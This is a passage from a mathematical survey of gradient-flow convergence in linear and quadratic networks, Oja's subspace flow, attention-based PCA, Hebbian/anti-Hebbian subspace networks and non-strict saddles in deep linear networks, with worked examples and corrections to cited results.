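From a rank-deficient start, the flow cannot reach the principal subspace, because the rank never rises. Tsuzuki and Ohki give the example of two identical columns, which stay identical, as the hidden units in the previous section do. Their common value x obeys dx/dt = (I − 2xxᵀ)Ax. For A = diag(3, 2, 1), almost every such start leads to x = ±(1/√2, 0, 0), where the reconstruction error is 1.5 instead of 0.5. *Global Convergence of Oja's Subspace Algorithm* (Chen et al., 1998) extends the convergence theory to starts of any rank and to singular covariance matrices, and describes how the limit depends on the start.

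This failure occurs only if the columns are exactly equal. If they differ by 10⁻⁶ along the second eigenvector, the difference grows like e^{2t} once the first component is in place, and becomes large after about 7 time units.

A rank-deficient saddle has, up to a rotation, a zero column, and its span is missing an eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue. The flow from identical columns converges to such a saddle. The flow from a full-rank start can pass close to it, but for almost every start it continues to the principal subspace. As in balanced two-layer networks, the escape rate is the largest missing eigenvalue if a column is zero and an eigenvalue gap otherwise. For A = diag(3, 2, 1.9), the rate is 2 at the saddle with the first eigenvector and a zero column, and 0.1 at the saddle with the first and third eigenvectors. If Oja's flow starts from orthonormal columns, it never comes near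 a rank-deficient saddle, because the columns stay orthonormal.

A rank-deficient minimum occurs in the factorisation flow when A has fewer positive eigenvalues than U has columns. The best UUᵀ then has rank below k, and the surplus columns should shrink to zero. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, and orthogonal to the other columns, a column of length s obeys

ds/dt = λs − s³.

If λ is negative, s vanishes exponentially. If λ is zero, s² = s(0)²/(1 + 2s(0)²t), which falls only like 1/(2t). From length 1, the squared length takes about 500,000 time units to reach 10⁻⁶, whereas with λ = −1 it takes less than 7. The reason is that the loss is flat to third order in this direction, like x⁴/4 at its minimum. (A penalty on the weights lowers all the eigenvalues by a constant, which removes this flatness but can also turn a saddle into a minimum.)

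### Exponential and polynomial convergence in quadratic networks

This difference in speed matters for networks whose hidden units square their input, because their output depends on the weights W only through WWᵀ. *On the Impact of Overparameterization* (2023) analyzes such a network, the student, as it learns from the outputs of another, the teacher, assuming infinitely many Gaussian examples. Gradient flow converges to the global minimum, and if the student has at least as many units as the teacher, it recovers the teacher perfectly. If the student has more units than the teacher, however, it converges only as a power of t, because the teacher's matrix has zero eigenvalues.

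Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, consider finitely many examples and widths that grow in proportion to the input dimension d. For training with a penalty on the weights, they reduce the late stages to dW/dt = (A − WWᵀ)W, which they too call the Oja flow. They prove their results on this flow, but the reduction relies on simplifying assumptions from statistical physics, which they support with simulations.

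Suppose that A is invertible with distinct eigenvalues, p of them positive, and that W has m columns. From almost every start, WWᵀ converges to the part of A that belongs to its m largest positive eigenvalues, or to all p positive ones if m > p. In both cases convergence is exponential:

| Width | Limit | WWᵀ approaches its limit like e^{−ct} for every c below |
|---|---|---|
| m ≤ p | rank m | min(2λ_m, λ_m − λ_{m+1}) |
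| m > p | rank p | min(2λ_p, \|λ_{p+1}\|) |

The flow can therefore converge exponentially to a low-rank limit, as long as no eigenvalue of A is zero. For A = diag(3, 2, 1) and m = 2, the bound is min(4, 1) = 1, which is again the eigenvalue gap.

As d grows, the eigenvalues crowd together and these rates typically shrink like 1/d. Martin and colleagues therefore also let d go to infinity before t, keeping m a fixed fraction of d. The squared distance between WWᵀ and its limit, divided by d, then falls like t⁻³ if W has more columns than there are positive eigenvalues, and like t⁻¹ if it has fewer columns than there are positive eigenvalues and fewer than there are input dimensions.

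Both exponents follow from counting the slow directions. At time t, the directions whose eigenvalues lie within about 1/t of the cutoff have not yet settled, and these make up a fraction of about 1/t. With surplus columns, the cutoff is zero and each unsettled direction contributes an error of about 1/t, or 1/t² when squared. With too few columns, the cutoff is the smallest eigenvalue that the network keeps, and the errors are of fixed size because the flow has not yet separated neighbouring eigenvectors.

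If there is a gap between the eigenvalues around the cutoff, convergence is still exponential even in this limit. For finite d, convergence becomes exponential after a time of order d. Simulations with random symmetric matrices match the predicted power laws, including their constants, until numerical precision or the finite dimension interferes. The theorem does not cover the critical case in which the number of columns equals the smaller of the number of positive eigenvalues and d.

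### Attention as a one-column flow

The argument from strict saddles also applies to a simplified version of attention, the operation a language model uses to combine the vectors, or tokens, in its input. Maulen-Soto and Boyer (2026), in *Attention-based PCA*, study a layer with a single trainable vector μ. The layer replaces each token X_i by a weighted average of all the tokens in the prompt, with the weight of X_j proportional to exp(β X_iᵀμμᵀX_j) for a fixed number β. The tokens are independent Gaussian vectors with covariance A, and training minimises the average squared distance between each token and its replacement.

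In an infinitely long prompt, the layer becomes linear and maps a token z to βAμμᵀz. The substitution v = √β A^{1/2}μ turns the loss into the average of ‖x − vvᵀx‖², which is the error of a linear autoencoder with tied weights and one hidden unit. If A has distinct positive eigenvalues, the critical points are μ = 0 and ±v_j/√(βλ_j), where v_j is the j-th eigenvector. The origin is a local maximum, the points with j ≥ 2 are strict saddles, and the two points with j = 1 are the global minima. Gradient flow therefore converges from almost every starting point to a multiple of the top eigenvector.

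The final approach differs from that of Oja's flow, because its rate is

2β min{λ_2(λ_1 − λ_2), λ_d(λ_1 − λ_d)},

which can be small even when the gap is large. With β = 1 and eigenvalues 3, 2 and 0.01, the rate is about 0.06, while Oja's flow has rate 1.

The layer is not linear for finite prompts, but Maulen-Soto and Boyer prove that, once the prompt is long enough, the loss has the same number of critical points of each type within a large ball as the infinite-prompt loss. The flow from a generic start then converges to a point near one of the two global minima of the infinite-prompt loss. Their theorem does not give the required prompt length.

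## A Hebbian network whose potential is not smooth at rank-deficient weights

When several neurons follow Oja's rule, the change in one synapse depends on the weights and activities of all the other neurons. A synapse has no obvious access to that information, so neuroscientists look for local rules, in which the change depends only on the two neurons that the synapse connects. *A Hebbian/Anti-Hebbian Neural Network for Linear Subspace Learning* (Pehlevan, Hu and Chklovskii, 2015) derives a network with such rules that learns the principal subspace. Its weights do not follow the gradient flow of a loss, and the function that eventually governs them has no gradient where the weights lose rank. Almost every initialization still leads to the principal subspace, at least when all the weights learn equally fast.

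### Local rules from a min–max problem

The network has n inputs and k < n neurons. The k×n matrix W holds the feedforward weights from the inputs to the neurons (here W is a single layer, not a product of layers). The k×k matrix M, symmetric and positive definite, holds the lateral weights between the neurons, which inhibit one another. For an input x, the activities y change at the rate Wx − My until they settle at y = M⁻¹Wx. The weights then change slightly:

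W ← W + 2η(yxᵀ − W), M ← M + (η/τ)(yyᵀ − M).

The feedforward rule is Hebbian, and the lateral rule is anti-Hebbian because two neurons that are active together inhibit each other more strongly afterwards. The parameter τ sets the relative learning speeds, which are equal at τ = ½.

Pehlevan, Sengupta and Chklovskii (2017), in *Why do similarity matching objectives lead to Hebbian/anti-Hebbian networks?*, explain where these rules come from. They start from T inputs, the columns of X, and look for outputs Y whose pairwise inner products match those of the inputs, which means minimising ‖XᵀX − YᵀY‖²/T². The best Y is the projection of the data onto the principal subspace, up to a rotation. This cost couples every sample to every other one, but two identities remove the coupling:

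−‖YXᵀ/T‖² = min over W of ‖W‖² − (2/T) Tr(WXYᵀ),

‖YYᵀ/T‖² = max over M of (2/T) Tr(MYYᵀ) − ‖M‖².

Each term on the right involves one weight and the activities of the two neurons that it connects, so the resulting updates are local. Solving for Y and dividing by 2 leaves a function of the weights alone,

f(W, M) = Tr(−M⁻¹WAWᵀ + WWᵀ − ½M²),

where A is the covariance of the inputs. W should minimise f and M should maximise it. If W acted alone, all the neurons would learn the top eigenvector. M can raise f when the rows of W overlap, and this pushes the rows apart.

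For small η the weights follow

dW/dt = 2(M⁻¹WA − W) = −∇_W f,

dM/dt = (1/τ)(M⁻¹WAWᵀM⁻¹ − M) = (1/τ)∇_M f.

This is gradient descent in W and gradient ascent in M, so f need not decrease along the flow, and the convergence proofs for gradient flow do not apply directly.

Let F = M⁻¹W, whose rows are the neurons' effective filters. Pehlevan and colleagues show that at every equilibrium these rows are orthonormal and span the same subspace as k eigenvectors of A, and that at a stable equilibrium these are the top k eigenvectors. For τ ≤ ½ the principal subspace is always stable. For larger τ it is stable only if τ < (λ_i² + λ_j²)/(2(λ_i − λ_j)²) for every pair of the top k eigenvalues. If the top eigenvalues are 3, 2 and 1, τ must be below 1.25. In their simulations, the weights keep oscillating when τ is above the limit. These results describe the flow only near its equilibria.

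### Equal learning speeds

Lipshutz and Lipshutz (2026) prove in *Global stability of a Hebbian/anti-Hebbian network for principal subspace learning* that if τ = ½, A is positive definite and λ_k > λ_{k+1}, then from almost every starting point the weights approach the set of equilibria whose filters span the principal subspace.

They divide the motion into two phases. In the first, M² approaches WWᵀ. At τ = ½ the terms containing A cancel when we subtract the derivatives of these two matrices, which leaves

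d(WWᵀ − M²)/dt = −4(WWᵀ − M²).

Every entry of WWᵀ − M² therefore shrinks exactly like e^{−4t}, and ‖WWᵀ − M²‖² like e^{−8t}, from every start and for every A. When the difference is zero, FFᵀ = M⁻¹WWᵀM⁻¹ = I, so the filters are orthonormal. Weights that start with M² = WWᵀ keep this property, and Lipshutz and Lipshutz suggest starting this way, for example with M = I and orthonormal rows in W, to skip the first phase.

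The same cancellation simplifies the motion of the filters to

dF/dt = 2M⁻¹FA(I − FᵀF).

If U = Fᵀ, this is Oja's flow for U with an extra factor 2M⁻¹ on the right, which changes the speeds. Near the principal subspace, M has eigenvalues λ_1, …, λ_k, so an error that mixes a kept eigenvector j with a dropped eigenvector i decays at the rate 2(1 − λ_i/λ_j). The slowest rate is 2(1 − λ_{k+1}/λ_k), which depends on the ratio of the eigenvalues, not their difference. It is 0.2 for eigenvalues of 1 and 0.9 and 0.002 for 100 and 99.9, whereas Oja's flow converges equally fast in both cases.

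### The potential on the invariant set

On the set where M² = WWᵀ, the lateral weights are M = S, with S = (WWᵀ)^{1/2}. Substituting this into f gives a function of W alone, the potential for the second phase:

V(W) = f(W, S) = Tr[−(WWᵀ)^{−1/2}WAWᵀ + ½WWᵀ].

Write W = SQ, where Q has orthonormal rows, and let B = QAQᵀ. The k×k matrix B is the covariance of the filtered inputs. Then V = Tr(½S² − SB), and completing the square gives

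V = ½‖S − B‖² − ½‖B‖².

The first term is zero when S equals the covariance B. The second is smallest when the rows of Q span the principal subspace. At a critical point, S = B and the rows of Q span the same subspace as k eigenvectors, so V = −½Σλ_i², where the sum is over the eigenvalues of those k eigenvectors.

For A = diag(3, 2, 1) and two neurons, the critical values of V are −6.5, −5 and −2.5. Adding 7, half the sum of the squared eigenvalues, gives 0.5, 2 and 4.5, the losses of a two-layer linear network that keeps the same pairs of eigenvalues. The two-layer network also has critical points with an idle hidden unit, which have no counterpart in V.

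With a single neuron, W is a vector w with length r and direction q. The variance of the inputs along q is b = qᵀAq, and the potential is V = ½r² − rb. For A = diag(2, ½), the minima are at w = (±2, 0), where V = −2, and the saddles are at w = (0, ±½), where V = −1/8.

### A kink instead of a saddle

At the origin, V for one neuron falls in every direction, with a slope between ½ and 2. The graph has a sharp peak there, like the tip of a cone, so V has no gradient at w = 0. The same happens whenever W loses rank. Suppose that one of two neurons has zero feedforward weights, and give it the weights εa, where a is a unit vector orthogonal to the other neuron's weights. V then changes by

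−|ε| aᵀAa + ½ε².

The fall is proportional to |ε|, not to ε² as in a two-layer linear network, so the idle configuration is not stationary.

The motion on the invariant set shows the consequence. S obeys

dS/dt = 2(B − S),

and no eigenvalue of B is below λ_n, the smallest eigenvalue of A, because the rows of Q are orthonormal. The smallest eigenvalue s of S therefore satisfies ds/dt ≥ 2(λ_n − s). For A = diag(2, ½) and one neuron, a weight vector of length 0.0001 grows at a speed of at least 1 straight away, and its length is at least 0.09 after 0.1 time units. The long wait near a strict saddle therefore does not occur near rank-deficient weights on the invariant set, although it still does near the saddles at (0, ±½).

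### The flow is not the ordinary gradient flow of V

Lipshutz and Lipshutz state that on the invariant set dW/dt = −2∇V(W). Direct differentiation contradicts this. For one neuron,

−∇V = 2Aw/‖w‖ − (wᵀAw)w/‖w‖³ − w,

while half the velocity is Aw/‖w‖ − w. At w = (1, 1)/√2 with A = diag(2, ½), half the velocity is (0.707, −0.354), but −∇V is (1.237, −0.884). The two vectors are not even parallel. Their components along w agree, but the component of −∇V at right angles to w is twice as large. As of December 2026 there appears to be no later version of the paper that amends the statement.

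The discrepancy arises because V depends on W both directly and through S. The velocity of W is minus the gradient of f with M held fixed, which leaves out the dependence through S. This omission would not matter if S maximised f for the given W, but in general S does not.

V nevertheless falls. Along the flow, for any τ, the chain rule gives

df/dt = −‖dW/dt‖² + τ‖dM/dt‖²,

since W descends f and M ascends it. On the invariant set at τ = ½, f equals V and the right-hand side becomes

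dV/dt = −2‖S − B‖² − 4‖QA(I − QᵀQ)‖².

Both terms are zero only if S = B and the rows of Q span eigenvectors of A, so V decreases everywhere except at its critical points. At the test point above, dV/dt is −2.375. Convergence on the invariant set is therefore unaffected. For starts off this set, Lipshutz and Lipshutz use the same incorrect gradient in their proof, but it is easy to correct. The difference between M and S adds a term to dV/dt that decays like e^{−4t} as long as W stays bounded and M stays away from singular matrices, which they prove separately. The term's total contribution is finite, so V still converges and the weights approach the equilibria.

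The flow is also a gradient flow of V if we measure length differently. Let a small change dW in the feedforward weights cause the change dS in S, and define the squared length of dW as ‖dW‖² − ½‖dS‖². This is positive for every nonzero change at a full-rank W. Since ∇_W f = −dW/dt and ∇_M f = ½dM/dt, the weights move in the direction in which V decreases fastest per unit of this length. With one neuron, the new measure halves the squared length of changes along w and does not affect changes at right angles to w.

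### The excluded starts

The set of volume zero in the theorem has two parts. The first contains the initial weights from which the flow converges to equilibria with the wrong eigenvectors. These equilibria are unstable, and a version of the avoidance theorem for general flows shows that this part has volume zero.

The second part consists of starts for which some eigenvector v of M satisfies Wᵀv = 0. An example is a neuron with zero feedforward weights and no lateral connections to the others. Its activity is always zero, so its feedforward weights never change, and its lateral weight to itself shrinks like e^{−2t}, which makes M approach a singular matrix. A start where W has low rank need not be in this set, because a lateral connection from an active neuron can drive a neuron with zero feedforward weights, and W can then gain rank. In Oja's flow, by contrast, the rank never changes.

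For one neuron and A = diag(2, ½) the excluded starts are easy to describe. For every positive starting value of M,

d ln(w_2/w_1)/dt = −3/M,

so the weight vector turns towards the first eigenvector unless w_1 = 0. The excluded starts form the plane w_1 = 0 in the three-dimensional space of (w_1, w_2, M). Its points with w_2 ≠ 0 lead to the saddles, and those with w_2 = 0 lead to M = 0.

A trajectory that starts near the second part escapes quickly. Consider one neuron with one input of variance 2, starting from M = 1. While w is tiny, M falls like e^{−2t}, which speeds up the growth of w, and w/M grows by the factor exp(2(e^{2t} − 1)). The ratio reaches 1 after about 1 time unit if w starts at 10⁻⁶, and after about 1.3 if it starts at 10⁻¹².

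Lipshutz and Lipshutz tested whether the two phases also appear when the network learns from one sample at a time. They simulated two neurons and four inputs with variances 0.5, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.05, and compared the flow with the online rules for 100 random starts, using 25,000 updates for the online rules. ‖WWᵀ − M²‖² fell like e^{−8t} for both, but for the online rules it levelled off at about t = 2.5 because the samples fluctuate randomly. From about t = 2, V approached its minimum more gradually. The formula for the slowest rate explains this, since it gives a rate of 2(1 − 0.2/0.25) = 0.4 for the error in the filters. V is quadratic near its minimum, so its excess should eventually fall like e^{−0.8t}, ten times more slowly than the first phase.

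### When the lateral weights are much faster

As τ tends to zero, M settles before W has moved noticeably. Centorrino, Bullo and Russo (2025), in *Similarity Matching Networks*, study this limit. For a fixed W of full rank, f is strongly concave in M, so M converges exponentially to the unique maximiser. Setting ∇_M f to zero gives M³ = WAWᵀ, hence M = (WAWᵀ)^{1/3}. Substituting this into f gives

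V_0(W) = ‖W‖² − (3/2)‖(WAWᵀ)^{1/3}‖².

This time the slow flow is dW/dt = −∇V_0 in the Euclidean metric. V_0 also depends on W through M, but this adds no term to the gradient, because M maximizes f, so a small change in M does not change f to first order.

Lipshutz and Lipshutz print V_0 with the wrong sign. For one neuron and one input of variance 2, the correct potential is w² − (3/2)·2^{2/3}|w|^{4/3}, which has the correct minima, w = ±2, with value −2. Reversing the sign would make these points maxima and leave the function with no lower bound. Centorrino and colleagues give the correct sign, but their potential is twice V_0 because their f is twice as large.

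They describe the potential as not differentiable where W loses rank, because the formula for its gradient contains (WAWᵀ)^{−1/3}. V_0 is smoother there than V, however. In the one-neuron example its slope at w = 0 exists and is zero, while its second derivative is −∞. The flow gives

d(|w|^{2/3})/dt = (4/3)(2^{2/3} − |w|^{2/3}),

so |w| reaches 1 within 0.75 time units from any nonzero start, however small. The origin is stationary, but a flow that starts near it leaves in a bounded time.

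Centorrino and colleagues prove that the slow flow converges to a global minimum from almost every full-rank start if two conjectures hold. The first is that W keeps full rank along the flow. The second is that the global minima are exactly the critical points that keep the top k eigenvectors, and that every other full-rank critical point is a strict saddle or a maximum. They support the conjectures with 10,000 simulations for each of three network sizes, the largest with 50 inputs and five neurons.

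Both conjectures follow from short calculations when A is positive definite. For the first, let σ be the smallest singular value of WA^{1/2}. Along the flow

dσ/dt ≥ 2σ^{1/3}(λ_n − σ^{2/3}),

so σ grows whenever it is small and can never reach zero. For the second, take a critical point that keeps an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ_j and drops one with a larger eigenvalue λ_i. Turning the corresponding weights by a small angle θ towards the dropped eigenvector changes V_0 by −λ_j(λ_i − λ_j)θ² to leading order, so the saddle is strict. V_0 has a global minimum because it grows without limit as W does. The minimum must have full rank, since at lower rank some directions have curvature −∞, so it keeps the top k eigenvectors.

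The limit describes infinitely fast lateral weights, but a real network has some positive τ. Centorrino and colleagues also simulated the full network, including the time the activities take to settle, at ten settings of the speeds with τ from 0.05 to 0.5. All the runs converged to the principal subspace. In a separate comparison of 500 runs, they started three with rank-deficient W, one each of rank 2, 1 and 0. Their network converged in these three runs, while the stepwise algorithm of Pehlevan and colleagues failed. When W = 0, the stepwise algorithm sets the activities to M⁻¹WX = 0, so W never changes. In the continuous network, the activities start at random values and push W off zero before they die away.

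### Between the two cases

Lipshutz and Lipshutz conjecture that almost every starting point leads to the principal subspace for all τ between 0 and ½. They expect the same two phases: M first approaches some function Φ_τ(W), and then the weights move along the set M = Φ_τ(W) while the potential V_τ(W) = f(W, Φ_τ(W)) falls. The function Φ_τ should change from (WAWᵀ)^{1/3} as τ tends to 0 to (WWᵀ)^{1/2} at τ = ½. They estimated these sets numerically for one input and one neuron, and the sets appear to move from one limit to the other. They expect a theorem on the persistence of invariant sets to prove the conjecture for τ close to ½, and consider the rest of the range the difficult part.

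They also conjecture that the second phase is the gradient flow of V_τ. The objection to the case τ = ½ applies here too, because at positive τ the lateral weights generally do not maximise f while W is still moving. The convergence conjecture does not require the second phase to be this gradient flow. By the formula for df/dt, V_τ decreases along the set if ‖dW/dt‖² exceeds τ‖dM/dt‖² away from the equilibria. This inequality holds at τ = ½, and a proof for smaller τ could try to establish it there too.

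## Non-strict saddles in networks of three or more layers

The proof that gradient flow reaches a global minimum from almost every starting point requires every saddle to be strict. Two-layer networks meet this condition. In networks with three or more layers, some saddles have no direction of negative curvature, and the ranks of partial products of the weight matrices determine which ones.

### Three weights in a row

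The smallest example is a chain of three scalar weights with the loss L = ½(xyz − 1)². Its partial derivatives are yz, xz and xy, each multiplied by xyz − 1. They all vanish on the surface xyz = 1, where the loss is zero, and wherever at least two of the three weights are zero. The saddles are therefore all the points on the three coordinate axes, whereas the network with two weights has a single saddle at the origin.

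Expanding the square gives L = ½ − xyz + ½(xyz)². Near the point (0, 0, c), the second-order part is −cxy, so the Hessian has eigenvalues c, −c and 0, with 0 in the z direction. The saddle is strict if c is not zero. For c > 0, setting x = y = ε for a small ε lowers the loss to ½ − cε² + c²ε⁴/2.

At the origin all the second derivatives are zero. Along x = y = z = ε the loss is

½ − ε³ + ε⁶/2,

so it falls only at third order. For ε = 0.1 it drops by about 0.001, whereas in the network with two weights the same step lowers it by about 0.01. The loss is below ½ near the origin in the four octants where xyz is positive and above ½ in the other four, so the origin is a saddle even though the Hessian there contains no information.

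The strict saddles on the axes come arbitrarily close to the origin, and their negative eigenvalue, −|c|, approaches zero as they near it. In a two-layer network, the lowest eigenvalue at a strict saddle can't approach zero while the weights stay bounded. The loss takes only finitely many values at critical points, so the saddles form a closed set. On any bounded part of this set, the lowest eigenvalue is continuous and always negative, so it stays below some fixed negative number. The nearly flat saddles of two-layer networks in the earlier examples all had at least one very large weight.

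A longer chain of N weights is at a saddle when at least two of them are zero. If exactly m are zero and the others have product p, a small perturbation changes the loss, to leading order, by −p times the product of the new values of those m weights. This term has order m, so the saddle is strict only if m = 2.

### Growing a missing component

Matrices behave similarly, because a missing component of the target has to grow along a path through the hidden layers. Take M = diag(3, 2, 1) and three layers, with two units in each hidden layer. Suppose that the first unit of each hidden layer carries the component 3. Let x be the weight from the second input to the second unit of the first hidden layer, y the weight from there to the second unit of the next hidden layer, and z the weight from there to the second output. If all other weights are zero, the loss is

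½(2 − xyz)² + ½,

which is the loss of the chain with a target of 2, plus a constant for the component 1. If x, y and z are all zero, setting each to ε gives 2.5 − 2ε³ + ε⁶/2. If y already has the value c, it is enough to set x = z = ε, which gives 2.5 − 2cε² + c²ε⁴/2. In a two-layer network the idle unit gives 2.5 − 2ε² + ε⁴/2. The extra layer therefore raises the order from two to three, unless one of the layers on the path already has a nonzero weight there.

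In *Avoidance of Non-Strict Saddle Points by Blow-Up*, Achour and colleagues expand the loss of an N-layer network around the point where all weights are zero. The lowest-order term in the weights is −tr(WXYᵀ), which has degree N, and the next has degree 2N. So if XYᵀ is not zero, the loss first falls at order N.

The other possible defect of a saddle is keeping a weaker component in place of a stronger one. In that case, the rotation described earlier lowers the loss at second order, whatever the network's depth.

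### The exact classification

In *The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks*, Achour and colleagues completely classify the critical points of the square loss. They make the same assumptions about the data as Kawaguchi and none about the hidden widths. Let r be the smallest layer width and k the rank of the product matrix at a critical point.

- If k = r and the product keeps the r strongest components, the point is a global minimum.
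- If the product keeps a weaker component while dropping a stronger one, the point is a strict saddle, whatever k is.
- If k < r and the product keeps exactly the k strongest components, the point is a saddle. It is non-strict if it is "tightened" and strict if it is not.

To define "tightened", choose two layers W_i and W_j with i > j. The remaining layers form two products. The inner product W_{i−1}···W_{j+1} contains the layers between the chosen two, and it is the identity if they are adjacent. The outer product,

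W_{j−1}···W_1 XYᵀ W_N···W_{i+1},

contains all the other layers, joined through the data matrix XYᵀ. At a critical point neither product has rank below k. The pair is tightened if at least one of the two products has rank exactly k, and the critical point is tightened if every pair is.

The definition reflects the second-order effect of changing two layers. If W_i and W_j both change by a small amount, the product matrix gains a second-order term containing both changes, and the effect of this term on the loss depends on the inner and the outer product. A new component can grow at second order only if both products transmit something besides the k kept components, so both must have rank above k. Achour and colleagues show that changing only these two layers can then lower the loss at second order. They multiply one of the changes by a number β, which makes the second-order coefficient aβ²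 + cβ with a ≥ 0 and c ≠ 0. This coefficient is negative for small β with the opposite sign to c.

If every pair is tightened, no direction in weight space has negative curvature. A change in two layers can turn a kept component towards a dropped one, which adds a second-order term that lowers the loss. But the kept components are stronger than the dropped ones, so the turn also adds a larger term that raises the loss. The proof covers every direction by writing the second-order coefficient as a sum of squares.

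The third case relies on the assumption that XYᵀ has full rank. If M had only k nonzero components, a product that kept them all would be a global minimum even though k < r.

### Testing the condition

A three-layer network has only three pairs to check.

| Layers that change | Inner product | Outer product | Tightened if |
|---|---|---|---|
| W_1 and W_2 | identity | XYᵀW_3 | W_3 has rank k |
| W_2 and W_3 | identity | W_1XYᵀ | W_1XYᵀ has rank k |
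| W_1 and W_3 | W_2 | XYᵀ | W_2 has rank k |

The identity and XYᵀ both have rank at least r, which is greater than k, so neither can make a pair tightened. So a saddle that keeps the k strongest components is non-strict exactly when W_3, W_2 and W_1XYᵀ all have rank k.

If we keep only the component 3 in the diag(3, 2, 1) example, k is 1. A nonzero x, y or z raises the rank of its layer to 2, so the saddle is non-strict only if all three are zero, as we also found from the loss formula. For the chain of three weights, k is 0 and the only non-strict saddle is the origin.

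XYᵀ belongs in the definition because a large weight on an irrelevant input does not help. Give the chain a second input that is uncorrelated with the first and with the target, and let b be its weight into the first hidden unit. The loss becomes

½(1 − xyz)² + ½(byz)².

At x = y = z = 0 and b = 5, the first layer is nonzero, but W_1XYᵀ = 0. The Hessian is still zero because the extra term is fourth order, so the saddle is non-strict. If x = 5 and the other weights are zero, the saddle is strict.

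With four layers, it is no longer enough to look at the ranks of the individual layers. Suppose that the middle hidden layer has two units and the other hidden layers have one, so that the product is

d(b_1c_1 + b_2c_2)a.

Here a is the first layer, (b_1, b_2) the second, (c_1, c_2) the third and d the last. Let a = d = 0, b = (1, 0) and c = (0, 1). Only two layers are zero, but the product of the other two is also 0, because the first middle unit has outgoing weight 0 and the second has incoming weight 0. All six pairs are tightened, the Hessian is zero, and the loss first falls at third order, for example when a = d = c_1 = ε. If c = (1, 0) instead, the product of the middle layers is 1 and the saddle is strict.

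### Balanced saddles are the flat ones

If at least three layers have rank k, the critical point is tightened. Any pair of layers leaves out at least one of these three, so one of the two products contains that layer as a factor and has rank at most k.

At a balanced critical point, the layers all have the same nonzero singular values, so each has rank k. With three or more layers, every balanced saddle that keeps the strongest components is therefore non-strict. Wendin and Altafini describe balanced critical points as having the least redundancy, because no hidden unit has weights beyond those the kept components need. With two layers, by contrast, balance guarantees negative curvature of at least a fixed size at saddles. Small initial weights are nearly balanced, so a deep network initialized near zero tends to pass near the flattest saddles, where the loss can plateau.

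Wendin and Altafini also point out that some flows cannot use the negative curvature of a strict saddle. If the target and all the initial layers are diagonal, the layers remain diagonal. For example, a three-layer network with hidden width 3 and target diag(3, 2, 1) has a strict saddle where it keeps only the component 2 and all its other weights are zero. The negative curvature is in the direction that rotates this component towards the component 3, which needs off-diagonal weights. With diagonal weights, the loss falls only at third order, by 3ε³ if the three weights of the component 3 each grow to ε. For diagonal starts, which have volume zero, this strict saddle therefore behaves like a non-strict one.

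### The best solutions of lower rank

At a non-strict saddle, the product matrix keeps only the k strongest components, so by the Eckart–Young theorem it minimises the regression loss ½‖Y − WX‖² over all matrices of rank at most k. A network that stopped there would have solved a rank-constrained regression problem, although its training objective has no such constraint. This is why these saddles appear in discussions of implicit regularisation, the tendency of training to favour simple solutions without an explicit penalty.

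Each k from 0 to r − 1 gives one possible loss value. In the example with two units per hidden layer, the non-strict saddles have loss 7 (nothing kept) or 2.5 (only the component 3 kept). The saddles with losses 6.5, 5, 4.5 and 2 are strict because they keep a weaker component and drop a stronger one.

Wendin and Altafini note that a narrow hidden layer creates no new non-strict saddles. If the hidden layers had three units each, the network could reach zero loss and would have non-strict saddles with losses 7, 2.5 and 0.5. Narrowing the hidden layers to two units makes the solution with loss 0.5 the global minimum, while those with losses 7 and 2.5 remain non-strict saddles.

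For every k < r, a network with at least three layers has both strict and non-strict saddles that compute the best map of rank k. The strict ones are usually more numerous. In the example network, which has 16 weights, the non-strict saddles with loss 2.5 form a family of dimension 6, while the strict saddles with the same product form families of dimension 7, 8 and 9. The non-strict saddles lie on the boundary of these larger families, just as the origin lies on the axes in the chain of three weights. Achour and colleagues expect non-strict saddles to be much rarer in general, but they leave open which kind training usually approaches.

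Lejay and colleagues prove, assuming only that XXᵀ is invertible, that a continuous path of decreasing loss connects every saddle, strict or not, to a global minimum. In the chain of three weights, x = y = z = t is such a path as t rises from 0 to 1. The proof covers both kinds of saddle because it does not use the Hessian, but for the same reason it does not show how flat the path is at the start.

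### What earlier results covered

Others had separated strict from non-strict saddles before Achour and colleagues, but their conditions covered only some cases. Kawaguchi proved that a saddle is strict if the product W_{N−1}···W_2 of all the middle layers has rank r, and noted that the point with all weights zero is non-strict when there are at least three layers. Chitour and colleagues required only that the product's rank exceed k, but made stronger assumptions about the data and the widths.

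Both conditions amount to checking one pair of layers, the first and last, and the product of the layers between them is W_{N−1}···W_2. In the chain of three weights, the conditions show that (0, c, 0) is strict but do not determine whether (c, 0, 0) and (0, 0, c) are strict, though both are. At those two points, the pair that is not tightened consists of adjacent layers.

Bah and colleagues showed that when the product matrix W ranges over the matrices of rank exactly k, every critical point of the regression loss is either a global minimum for that rank or a strict saddle. Unlike Kawaguchi, they do not need XYᵀ to have full rank or the singular values of M to be distinct. It follows that a saddle of the layered loss is strict whenever its product does not minimize the loss among matrices of its rank. If the product does minimize it, whether the saddle is strict depends on how the layers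 factor the product, and the tightened condition settles this case.

Only the third of the four premises for global convergence, that every saddle is strict, fails for deeper networks. The avoidance theorem still rules out the strict saddles, so from almost every starting point the flow ends at either a global minimum or a non-strict saddle. In both cases the product of the weight matrices has the lowest loss of any map of its rank. Bah and colleagues prove this for any depth and conjecture that the rank is almost always the largest possible, r.

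The earlier example x³ + x⁴/4 showed that the conclusion can fail without the missing premise. Whether it can also fail in a linear network depends on the third- and higher-order terms of the loss.

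## What is proved about avoiding non-strict saddles

In networks with three or more layers, the avoidance theorem shows that gradient flow from almost every starting point does not converge to a strict saddle, but the theorem does not cover non-strict saddles. It is not known in general whether almost every starting point avoids those too. The conserved imbalance resolves this question for some networks, and the newer blow-up method resolves it for some saddles where the Hessian vanishes.

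### The overfitting conjecture

Chitour and colleagues posed the problem in 2018 as the "overfitting conjecture" that the flow converges to a global minimum from almost every start. Equivalently, the union of all the saddles' stable sets has volume zero. They assume that the hidden layers are at least as wide as the output and that the data matrices X and Y have full rank. The global minimum is then the ordinary least-squares solution YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹, which can fit noise in the training data, hence the name.

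Chitour and colleagues proved the two-layer case for almost every data set. They showed that at each saddle the Hessian is zero only along the family of saddles, so small displacements in every other direction grow or shrink exponentially. This property can fail with three layers. For the loss ½(xyz − 1)², the Hessian at the origin is zero in all three dimensions, although the saddles there form only the three axes. Chitour and colleagues expect a proof "(or a disproof)" for deeper networks to need a global analysis of which starting points lead to saddles.

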